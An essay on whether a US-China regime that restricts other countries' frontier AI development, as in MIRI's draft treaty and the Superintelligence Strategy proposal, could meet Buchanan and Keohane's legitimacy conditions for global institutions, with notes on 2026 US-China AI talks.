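# Legitimacy Conditions for Global Institutions, Applied to a Great-Power Regime That Suppresses Other AI Projects

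## Proposals for great powers to stop other countries' AI projects

Since 2025, several AI researchers and a former head of Google have proposed that the most powerful states should keep others from building the most advanced artificial intelligence. The proposals differ over whom to stop and whether the powers would also stop building it themselves. All of them stem from the worry that a single project in any country might do catastrophic harm to people in every other country.

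Such an arrangement would let a few governments decide what other states, companies and universities may do with a technology that has very wide uses. It would also eventually have to pressure people who never accepted it. This raises the question of whether it would have any right to do so, as well as whether it would work. In 2006 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test for the legitimacy of global institutions. They had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, but the test can also apply here.

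Three technical terms come up often. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, which makes recent headlines confusing.) Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

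### Legitimacy and justice

"Legitimacy" has two senses that people often don't distinguish in ordinary speech. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that it may make and enforce rules and that others have moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since propaganda could win wide acceptance for an institution with no right to rule, and people might widely distrust one that has it. If most Americans and Chinese approved of a joint ban on other countries' AI projects, their approval would not settle whether a government in Jakarta had any moral reason to obey. Belief still matters in practice, since an institution that few people trust has to rely more on force.

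Legitimacy asks for less than justice. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for the lower bar. People disagree about what justice requires, often reasonably, and institutions need support from people on different sides of that disagreement. And even if everyone agreed, progress towards justice takes working institutions, so refusing to support any institution until it is fully just would defeat the purpose. Suppose that a regime stopped dangerous AI projects but shared out the benefits of permitted AI meanly, so that poor countries got little. Those countries would have a complaint of justice. It would not follow that they could ignore the ban, much as a citizen who rightly thinks the tax code unfair does not thereby get to stop paying. (Gross injustice is another matter, and the test has a condition for it.)

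Legitimacy also differs from mere advantage. A government may comply because sanctions would cost it more than its AI programme is worth, but that reason lasts only as long as the threat does. If the regime were legitimate, the government would have a reason to comply even when it could cheat undetected.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The more detailed of the two proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leading figures argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The team wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until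 people know how to build it safely, and thinks a halt must cover every country. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the team expects the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

The draft restricts both things that make AI systems more capable, compute and ideas. On compute it sets a series of thresholds:

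- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may carry out a training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over its code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement has its own ceiling, 10²³ FLOP.

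These limits are tight enough that the agreement would have forbidden the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, neither of which was the most advanced model of 2025. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

To enforce its limits on training, the coalition would locate existing AI chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new chips from the factory. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² operations, where reporting becomes mandatory, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster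 could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily while staying far below the prohibited scale.

The restriction on research is the more unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. If that rate held for five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and the ceiling would be much less effective. So the draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

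The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that sets policy, adopts the budget, approves surprise inspections and appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The Council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other states could sign the agreement, and the Council could invite some of them to its deliberations or later admit them as members. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and keeps the agreement easy to amend.

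Under Article I, each party undertakes to assist, or at least not to impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states. Only parties may own or operate, under supervision, the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unmonitored; non-parties are denied this access "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Under the definitions, the coalition is also to assume that any AI development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. The limits bind the parties, but if the coalition applied the same presumption to non-parties, as the logic of Article I suggests, a country that trained its own equivalent of DeepSeek-R1 for use in its schools would be treated as trying to build something that could destroy humanity, and would have to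 prove otherwise.

Scher and colleagues expect few holdouts. They think the influence of the United States and China would lead nearly all states to join, some reluctantly, for security and for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Economic sanctions might persuade the rest. Their main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The nuclear order survived these four failures, whereas on MIRI's premises a single failure with superintelligence could cause human extinction. The design therefore depends far more on suppressing holdouts than the nuclear treaty did. A signature obtained by threat of sanctions would also be poor evidence of legitimacy in either sense, since it would not show that the coalition had a right to rule or that the signatory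 believed it had.

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal gives up beneficial AI capabilities, cedes the American lead, could leak sensitive information through inspections and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They judge these risks smaller than those of continuing to race. In 2025 they acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and suggested a staged approach beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

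### Deterrence among powers, denial for "rogue actors"

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is much more pessimistic about what governments will agree to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They assume that states will compete over AI whatever anyone proposes, and look for a way to make the competition survivable.

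Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one state races to build superintelligence, it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals completely. Either way, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that foresees this has reason not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend, among other things, that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent to one another, and build them far from cities.

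MAIM involves no common authority. Each power watches the others and acts on its own judgement. One might ask whether a particular act of sabotage was justified, but the question of a right to rule hardly arises, because no institution issues rules that others have reason to obey. The nonproliferation half of the strategy comes closer to rule. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track high-end AI chips and prevent their smuggling, protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and press AI companies to adopt safeguards against misuse. The targets are "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that open-weight models add to the danger.

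One argument for these proposals is that all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists. That seems right, but it is harder to say the same about limiting the capabilities of pariah states, which are themselves nations and presumably have no interest in their own exclusion. Somebody also has to decide which states are pariahs, and the states best placed to decide are those that already have AI chips.

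### From chip controls to air strikes

Combining the two proposals gives a list of measures that a regime might use against an outside project, meaning an effort to build advanced AI by a state, firm or open-source group that is not a member. The measures below are ordered by how directly they intrude on another country, which may not match the order of how many people they hurt.

The most basic measure is denying other countries AI chips, and both proposals rely on it. To the extent that this works, it is because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and only a few firms can make them. Unlike other measures, it takes effect before a project exists, because a country that cannot buy the chips cannot train the model, whatever it intended to use the model for.

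Scher and colleagues list diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans as the standard tools, to be used when export controls have failed or when someone is found to be working towards superintelligence. A sanctioned country can still go ahead with its project despite the penalties.

More severe measures are meant to wreck a project rather than make it more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues write that cyber sabotage could take the form of covert operations that degrade a training run, so that the developer spends months and a great deal of money on a model that does not work. The most severe measure is physical attack. They write of "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters", which means bombing or otherwise destroying the buildings and machines.

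Scher and colleagues are vaguer about these more severe steps. Their overview says countries "could escalate to other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" a project, and cites past cases in which states intervened to stop violations of arms-control agreements. Their draft agreement has an article on "Protective Actions" and a separate process for settling disputes, which is meant to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions.

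The upper rungs are hard to carry over from one proposal to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce sabotage as a threat between superpowers, each of which can retaliate in kind. A small state could not, so a regime that sabotaged a data centre there would be using the methods of deterrence without the mutual danger that gives the powers a reason for restraint.

### Two versions of the regime

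The great powers' policy on their own AI matters at least as much as their actions against other countries' projects. In an equal-limits regime, they accept the same limits on AI development that they impose on everyone else. In an exempt-powers regime, they keep building what they forbid others to build. The powers could use identical means of enforcement in both regimes, such as export licences, but they would give outsiders very different reasons to stop.

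The MIRI draft comes near the equal-limits version. Each party, including the United States and China, agrees not to develop superintelligence and to hold every developer on its territory to the same limits. The parties are not fully equal, however, because the two founding powers hold the vetoes, supply the inspectors who must approve every medium-sized training run, and could revise the thresholds by agreement between themselves. The same limits would also affect countries differently. The draft mainly restricts training, so companies that already have powerful models could keep running them, while a country with none could not train its own above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to use other people's.

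*Superintelligence Strategy* is closer to the exempt-powers version, because the leading states continue to compete in building AI while denying chips and weights to those they regard as rogue. It is only a partial example, because few are excluded and most countries could still build what they could afford. The powers also constrain each other, since any state that raced for dominance would risk sabotage by the others.

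In a complete exempt-powers regime, two or three governments would jointly bar all other countries, Brazil and France as well as North Korea, from AI work that they continued themselves. Neither proposal recommends this, so the case is hypothetical, but there are two reasons to take it seriously. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Scher and colleagues draw, let five states keep nuclear weapons while the other parties renounced them. And two governments that controlled the chips and the inspectors might be tempted to relax the rules for themselves.

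### What exists as of December 2026

No regime of either kind exists. The United States and China have agreed only to talk. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI, which it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day, calling it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

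Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. These measures are useful and resemble the confidence-building stage with which the MIRI plan would begin, but they do not limit anyone's AI development. The working details of the incident channel were still unsettled as of November 19, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

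On that day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of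 military AI*). The agreement concerns how armies use AI, not who may build it.

It is hard to tell whether Trump and Xi want to go further. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the same summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). The two remarks may be compatible if he means rules that Washington and Beijing settle between themselves. That would be a step towards great-power management of AI, but nothing more definite has followed. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that promised dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'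 from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The only rung of the ladder plainly in use is the denial of chips, which the United States is applying to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company concerned has its headquarters in the United States. Beijing threatened countermeasures. So the two states that would have to run the MIRI coalition together are now trying to hold each other back, and five other countries face restrictions as a result.

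## The Buchanan-Keohane standard and how its conditions combine

In the years before 2006, protesters and scholars were arguing over whether bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) had any right to make rules for the world. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a public test that people with different politics could use in such arguments. The test falls between two existing views, both of which they thought were wrong. One was that an institution is legitimate if states have agreed to it under international law. The other was that it must be as democratic as people now expect a state to be. They proposed the test only "for the time being", because global institutions were new and people had only recently begun to think seriously about what justice on a world scale involves.

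### Why institutions need a shared moral test

The argument starts from the benefits of global institutions, which create rules and information that let states coordinate, make promises more credible, and offer peaceful ways to settle disputes. Institutions may fail to provide much of this unless governments treat the rules as binding and everyone else at least doesn't interfere. So people have to coordinate on which institution to support before it can help them solve other coordination problems.

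Agreeing on one arrangement is sometimes easy. Few drivers care whether traffic keeps left or right, so once a country has picked a side, self-interest keeps most people to it, and Buchanan and Keohane think no question of legitimacy arises. Agreeing on a global institution is harder because the parties care which one they get. Suppose all governments agreed that somebody should inspect large AI training runs, and that any of several inspectorates would be better than none. India might still want a UN agency while the United States wanted American inspectors. If each held out for its favourite, there would be no inspections.

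Because legitimacy requires less than justice, people with different moral views can agree that an institution is good enough to support even though it is nobody's ideal. If an institution is legitimate but flawed, critics should try to reform it rather than reject it outright.

Institutions should not rely on self-interest alone, partly because threats do not last. Buchanan and Keohane also point out that people care about fairness. Someone who wants a pollution treaty to clean the air also wants it to share out its costs fairly, and may withhold support if it does not.

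The argument fits an AI regime less neatly than it fits the WTO. It assumes that the parties agree some institution would be better than none but disagree about which one. Governments have not reached that agreement about superintelligence. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will see no benefit in coordinating to prevent it, and a shared moral standard cannot settle a dispute about whether a technology is likely to kill people.

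### Content-independent reasons

If an institution is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to rule, people should have some reason to follow its rules, even ones they think are mistaken. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent because they don't depend on whether a person thinks the rule itself is good. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has a reason to follow each of them, including the ones she considers pointless.

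Suppose a weather service in Brazil wants to train a forecasting model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Its engineers correctly believe that the model could predict rain and do nothing dangerous. Stopping this run would prevent no harm, so the content of the rule gives them no reason to stop. If the regime were legitimate, they would still have a reason, because a body with the right to set the ceiling had set it. Otherwise, their only reason might be fear of penalties. By contrast, a laboratory that planned to train a model to design pathogens should stop whether or not any institution had forbidden it.

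A regime that enforces a numerical threshold depends heavily on reasons of this kind. The MIRI ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations, which is easier to verify than danger, so it would restrict harmless projects along with harmful ones. Its defenders could not persuade every developer that the ceiling made sense in their own case, so they would need developers to accept that the coalition was entitled to set a limit.

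Legitimacy requires content-independent reasons that are moral. A government might find that it does better by following all of an institution's rules than by weighing each one, but that would be a reason of self-interest. Buchanan and Keohane allow the moral reasons to be outweighed, deliberately requiring less than philosophers usually require of states. On the usual view, a legitimate state's subjects have a duty to obey all its rules, and the state may use force both to secure obedience and to keep others from taking over its role. Buchanan and Keohane consider this too strong for global institutions, which generally have no coercive power and need only be justified in attaching costs to breaking their rules.

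If a regime suppresses other AI projects by refusing to sell chips to a rule-breaker, that fits fairly well within Buchanan and Keohane's modest idea of legitimacy, as one of the consequences an institution may attach to non-compliance. Destroying the rule-breaker's data centre does not fit, because it is coercion to exclude someone else from the regime's domain, a power they reserve for states. So even a regime that fully met their 2006 standard would have shown a right to set thresholds much more clearly than a right to use force, which would need a further argument.

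### Three tests that Buchanan and Keohane reject

The simplest rival test is state consent, which counts an institution as legitimate if states created it through the recognised procedures of international law. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' human rights. Such governments are themselves illegitimate, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate.

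Buchanan and Keohane think the harm of giving every tyranny a veto over valuable institutions outweighs the protection that a state consent requirement might offer weak countries. A defender of the requirement might say that strong countries cannot impose an institution that needs everyone's agreement. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states form the majority in multilateral institutions, and generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside such institutions than within them.

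That last point is persuasive about the WTO but much less so here. The MIRI draft's Executive Council would begin with two members, both powerful states. To a small country, the Council's decisions might look a lot like great powers acting together as they please. The worry about tyrants' vetoes still applies, but weak states have a stronger case for some say in this regime than in the institutions that the 2006 argument was about.

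Limiting the consent test to democratic states excludes tyrannies, and Buchanan and Keohane accept much of this narrower test. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. States might show that their consent is ongoing by reaffirming the founding treaty from time to time. The presumption allows for exceptions. An institution can be legitimate even if a few democracies prefer to stay out, as Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002. An institution for preventing unjust wars also does not become illegitimate because a democracy waging such a war opposes it.

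But they deny that democratic consent is enough, for three reasons. First, a small democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, given what it would lose, so its consent is not fully voluntary. They cite Richard Steinberg's study of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries had such unattractive alternatives that their consent was nominal. Second, voters have almost no control over the daily decisions of an institution's officials, because they elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends delegates, who oversee the staff. Third, many of the people whom an institution affects do not live in democracies. Since democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other states, an institution that answered only to them might work against the world's poorest people.

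Buchanan and Keohane argue that the conditions for global democracy, in which everyone in the world would have an equal say, do not exist and will not in the foreseeable future. There is no worldwide political structure through which people could control global institutions, and a federation built from existing states would include undemocratic ones. There is also no global public that regularly discusses common problems within an agreed framework. A democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials, which would be even harder to provide worldwide. If legitimacy required global democracy, no global institution could be legitimate any time soon, however much good it did.

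### The Complex Standard

Buchanan and Keohane call their alternative the Complex Standard. It has three elements:

- Democratic states give the institution their ongoing consent.
- The institution meets three substantive conditions. Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights. Comparative benefit means that no feasible, accessible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly greater benefits. Institutional integrity means that its conduct does not depart grossly from its declared procedures and goals.
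- The institution is open enough for outsiders to judge it, contest its aims and get them revised, which requires independent people or groups outside it who check and explain what it discloses.

Openness matters partly because the substantive conditions are hard for outsiders to apply. Officials know more about their institution than anyone else does and may prefer to keep it that way. Well-informed people also disagree about how much an institution owes to the poor, or to countries with little influence over it, and need a way to keep debating it. An institution's legitimacy therefore depends partly on its surroundings. Without independent watchdogs, it would fall short of the standard however well its officials behaved.

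The standard is a response to six requirements, which Buchanan and Keohane draw largely from the failures of the rival tests:

1. People who disagree about justice should be able to use it to support the same institutions. They need to agree only that institutions must not violate the most widely recognised human rights, that benefit and integrity matter, and that they should keep discussing the rest.
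2. It should not demand full justice, but should exclude extremely unjust institutions. Minimal moral acceptability excludes them.
3. It should treat the consent of democratic states as presumptively necessary and never as sufficient.
4. It should do without global democracy but promote the values behind it, among them equal regard for everyone's fundamental interests and decisions reached through reasoned discussion. Openness serves these values by giving people everywhere the information they need to object.
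5. It should allow for changes in an institution's goals as well as its methods, which is why outsiders must be able to contest both.
6. It should deal with the discretion of officials and with the tendency of democracies to disregard foreigners. Independent monitors keep watch on the officials and speak up for people whom democratic governments overlook, while the human-rights condition protects the most vulnerable.

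A great-power regime might find it unexpectedly hard to meet the fifth requirement of the 2006 standard, that outsiders have a real opportunity to contest its aims. The MIRI draft has a single purpose, preventing the premature creation of superintelligence, and lets the Council change the details. An outsider would be contesting the regime's aims if she argued that it should also share the benefits of permitted AI more widely, or that it had exaggerated the danger.

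### A matter of degree

Buchanan and Keohane call the three substantive conditions presumptive. An institution that fails one is presumed illegitimate, but in extraordinary circumstances its defenders might be able to rebut that presumption. Buchanan and Keohane also compare the conditions to what the philosopher John Rawls called counting principles. The more of the conditions an institution satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

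Suppose three agencies track AI chips. The first meets all three conditions. The second respects human rights and does more good than any available alternative, but it regularly lets one powerful member skip inspections its rules require. The third exempts all its friends, could easily be replaced by something better, and has its critics jailed. If the conditions are a checklist, the second and third agencies both fail, with no distinction between them. If the conditions are counting principles, the second agency has a weaker claim to legitimacy than the first but a much stronger one than the third, and it could improve its claim by inspecting the powerful member. People who depended on its work would have reason to press for those inspections before they stopped cooperating.

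Rawls used the term "counting principles" for something slightly different. Mandle (2015) explains in *Counting principles* that Rawls meant principles of rational choice that a person's plan of life must satisfy to be rational, though satisfying them is not enough. Buchanan and Keohane, by contrast, say it would be excessive to call their own conditions strictly necessary. They seem to take from Rawls mainly the idea that conditions add up.

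Adding up the conditions gives a clear ranking when one institution does at least as well as another on every condition and better on some. When one regime does more good and another breaks its own rules less often, it gives no ranking unless somebody decides how much benefit makes up for how much rule-breaking. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that trade-offs between comparative benefit and the other criteria raise the most difficult issues, but they offer no general way of making them. They also do not say how strong a claim must be before it amounts to a right to rule. A weak claim may simply give people a weak reason to comply, but a government ordered to shut down a laboratory still has to decide whether to do it.

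The conditions also do different jobs, so they cannot count equally in every combination. An agency that harms nobody, keeps to its rules and accomplishes nothing satisfies two of the three conditions, but hardly anyone has a reason to support it. The closing argument of the 2006 paper explains why. An institution can provide certain goods only if people coordinate, and they can coordinate without excessive burdens only if they take its rules as presumptively binding. This gives them a content-independent reason to comply. Minimal moral acceptability does not by itself give anyone a reason to comply, but it removes the more serious moral objections that would otherwise undercut the content-independent reason. Integrity gives people grounds to expect that the benefits will continue, and openness makes it possible to improve the institution and raise the standards it has to meet.

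Comparative benefit is especially important for a regime that suppresses AI projects. If advanced AI turned out to be safe, or if the regime could not prevent dangerous projects, good conduct by its inspectors would do little to support its claim to rule.

One objection is that being useful never gives anybody a right to rule. A neighbour who would manage your money better than you do does not acquire authority over your bank account. Buchanan and Keohane can answer that the goods global institutions provide depend on common rules, whereas your finances do not depend on everyone in the street following the same rules. They also require an institution to meet other conditions before its benefits amount to a right to rule. I think this answer works better against countries that could wreck the regime than against the Brazilian weather service, whose disobedience would endanger nobody. For the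 weather service, they would have to reply that nobody could enforce the ceiling if everyone with a harmless project made an exception for it. That argument is respectable, but it rests on fairness to those who comply, and it is weaker if the great powers have exempted themselves.

Most of the conditions concern conduct over time, such as persisting in injustice or showing a pattern of broken promises. A proposed regime has no conduct yet, so one can judge it only provisionally, by its rules and the incentives of the people who would run it.

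### One standard or several

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) criticises the whole standard. It argues that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreement as a lack of knowledge, so that better information and more discussion look like the cure. It instead treats the elements of the standard as distinct values by which people might justify an institution. The important questions would then be how political authority is justified and to whom. An American and an Indian might have identical information about a chip ban and still disagree about it, because the ban leaves the United States with an AI industry and India without one. More transparency would help both of them see this, but it would not make the ban easier to justify to the Indian.

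Eva Erman, a political scientist at Stockholm University, questions the assumption that one standard should apply to institutions that do different things. In *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (British Journal of Political Science, 2018), she explores the idea that the right principle of legitimacy may depend on a body's function, such as making law, making policy, implementing it or monitoring compliance. She argues that theorists had not examined this idea systematically, and sketches an account with five principles that vary with function. The idea is appealing because theories of legitimacy usually begin with a body that makes rules and the people subject to them, but many global bodies, such as international courts, have other jobs.

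The MIRI coalition would combine several of these functions. Its Council would set policy, a technical body would count chips and review training runs, and member states would impose sanctions or go further. Buchanan and Keohane would ask whether the coalition as a whole has the right to rule. On an approach like Erman's, we could judge each function separately. For instance, it seems reasonable for affected countries to have a say in where the Council sets the ceiling. The people who count chips should be accurate and impartial, but it is much less clear that they should take instructions from the countries whose chips they count.

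*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) similarly asks whether different kinds of decision-making about AI need different standards. It notes that Google and an EU expert group have both declared that AI should not reinforce biases. Although the two statements are nearly the same, who adopts such a rule, and on what authority, may matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy. The paper also separates approaches that judge AI governance by its outcomes from those that look at how governance happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) warns that the usual focus on good and bad outcomes may lead people to overlook procedure. MIRI's case is clearly outcome-based, since nearly everything in it follows from the aim of avoiding extinction. The Complex Standard is less open to this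 criticism because, although comparative benefit is about outcomes, consent, integrity and openness are largely about how an institution makes and applies its decisions.

Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, ask three questions: what should be legitimately controlled, who should have a say, and how legitimate governance of AI should come about. The 2006 standard has relatively little bearing on the last question, because Buchanan and Keohane look mainly at whether an institution has consent and behaves well from now on. Under that standard, two great powers could apparently impose a regime on the world, win the consent of the democracies afterwards, and end up with a legitimate institution, which some people will find too forgiving.

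Hilbrich (2021), in *Legitimacy as the right to function*, observes that many global institutions neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations, and proposes a looser concept of legitimacy for them, as a right to function. This concept would suit the AI incident channel that the United States and China have discussed, which would only pass on information, but not a regime that punished outsiders, because such a regime would be coercive.

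Buchanan and Keohane defend a single standard because they want an account general enough to avoid moral requirements that apply only to some institutions. The standard is also supposed to help people who disagree to support the same institutions, and they would have more to disagree about if they first had to settle which function each institution performs and which principles go with it. The two approaches are closer than they look, because Buchanan and Keohane accept that some institutions have a larger role than others in securing human rights and that a theory of legitimacy has to take account of this.

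Functions can also be hard to tell apart. On paper, the inspectors in the MIRI draft would monitor compliance, but an inspector who can withhold approval from a training run is helping to decide who may build AI. If monitors faced an easier test than rule-makers, the great powers would have an incentive to label as much of their rule as possible "monitoring".

Still, something like Erman's distinction is useful for a regime whose methods run from export licences to air strikes. Judging each measure separately keeps the merits of careful chip tracking from making the bombing of data centres look more acceptable than it is. But this separation should not let the chip trackers disclaim the rules they help to enforce, because if the Council had no right to rule, an accurate count of other countries' chips would only help it to rule more effectively.

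## Coercing states that never agreed

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard with bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the International Criminal Court in mind. They observe that such bodies need the consent of states for their design and major actions, and "generally do not wield coercive power". A regime that sabotaged AI projects in countries outside it would be coercing those countries without their consent, so there is reason to doubt that the standard applies to it.

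How poorly the legitimacy conditions fit depends on the country and the measure. Under the MIRI draft, countries that signed would have accepted the limits, much as WTO members accept trade rules, but the parties would also try to stop projects in countries that had not signed. Refusing to sell Indonesia chips would not be coercive, because it forces nobody to do anything, but threatening a Korean company that wants to sell them would coerce that company. Secretly corrupting an Indonesian training run would go further, because it would leave the Indonesians no choice at all.

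The UN Security Council is the one body on Buchanan and Keohane's list that can authorise war, and it can also order sanctions. But nearly every state accepted these powers in advance by joining the UN, whereas Indonesia has made no such agreement with the United States and China. The two countries could rely on the consent of UN members by acting through the Security Council, but then France, Britain or Russia could veto their decisions.

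### The heavier burden on a coercive regime

Keohane's lecture *Governance and Legitimacy* (2007) applied a version of the standard to territories under foreign rule, such as Kosovo under the UN and Iraq under the Americans. In reply, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called global institutions "secondary governments" because they rely on national governments to carry out their decisions. If the WTO rules against a Brazilian tariff, only the Brazilian government can change it, and Brazilian voters can punish that government. Scharpf therefore thought the WTO might face a less demanding standard than a state does, but that humanitarian interventions have to meet the standard for states.

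The exception seems to exist because intervening forces deal with the population directly, as would a coalition that destroyed a data centre. By Scharpf's reasoning, the coalition would need something like a government's legitimacy with the engineers whose work it wrecked, but it would have no parliament or courts in which they could object.

Adams reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Institutional Legitimacy*. Institutions that force people to follow their rules must meet "considerably more stringent standards", because forcing people is on its face a violation of their rights. At a minimum, such an institution must be necessary for a morally mandatory goal, meaning one that people are not free to ignore. Preventing human extinction is such a goal if anything is, but keeping ahead of commercial rivals is not. An equal-limits regime could at least appeal to the right sort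 of goal. The members of an exempt-powers regime would have to explain why preventing a catastrophe required them to keep building what they forbade others to build.

A defender of the 2006 standard can reply that its conditions are the minimum a coercive regime must meet. An institution that did no good, or that jailed its critics, would have no right to rule even if it relied on persuasion, so it certainly has none when it uses sabotage. A coercive regime that meets the conditions would still need further justification. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. People who have agreed to an institution might accept such trade-offs in return for its benefits, but it is less clear why people who never agreed should.

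Could a great-power regime claim the easier terms that Keohane allowed for foreign rule in 2007? His four criteria were minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit, integrity, and epistemic quality (roughly, openness and a ban on building institutions on demonstrable falsehoods). They did not include the consent of democracies. He thought the UN should keep control of Kosovo until the Serb minority was safe, but that American rule could "never be legitimate for Iraqis", and he urged withdrawal within a year.

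Keohane relaxed the usual standards of legitimacy because places like Kosovo and Iraq lacked both a strong government and a public that saw itself as one community. Brazil and France have both. Scharpf pointed out that, by the logic of Keohane's lecture, the standards should rise again as a country becomes better able to govern itself. If so, a regime needs a stronger justification for coercing France than for taking over the functions of a collapsed state, and it cannot rely on the relaxed standards when it coerces the countries most able to build advanced AI.

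### One act of prevention and a right to rule

Suppose a laboratory abroad is days from releasing a model that could guide anyone through making a dangerous virus, and the local government will not act. American agents might well be justified in secretly corrupting the model files, just as you may break down a neighbour's door to stop a murder. But that would not entitle the United States to set rules for that country from then on.

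Buchanan and Keohane's definition reflects this difference. It requires that agents be justified in acting and that others have content-independent reasons to comply, meaning reasons that don't depend on what they are told to do. In the virus case, only the first condition is met. The danger gives the laboratory an excellent reason to stop, but it would have that reason even if Washington had never heard of it.

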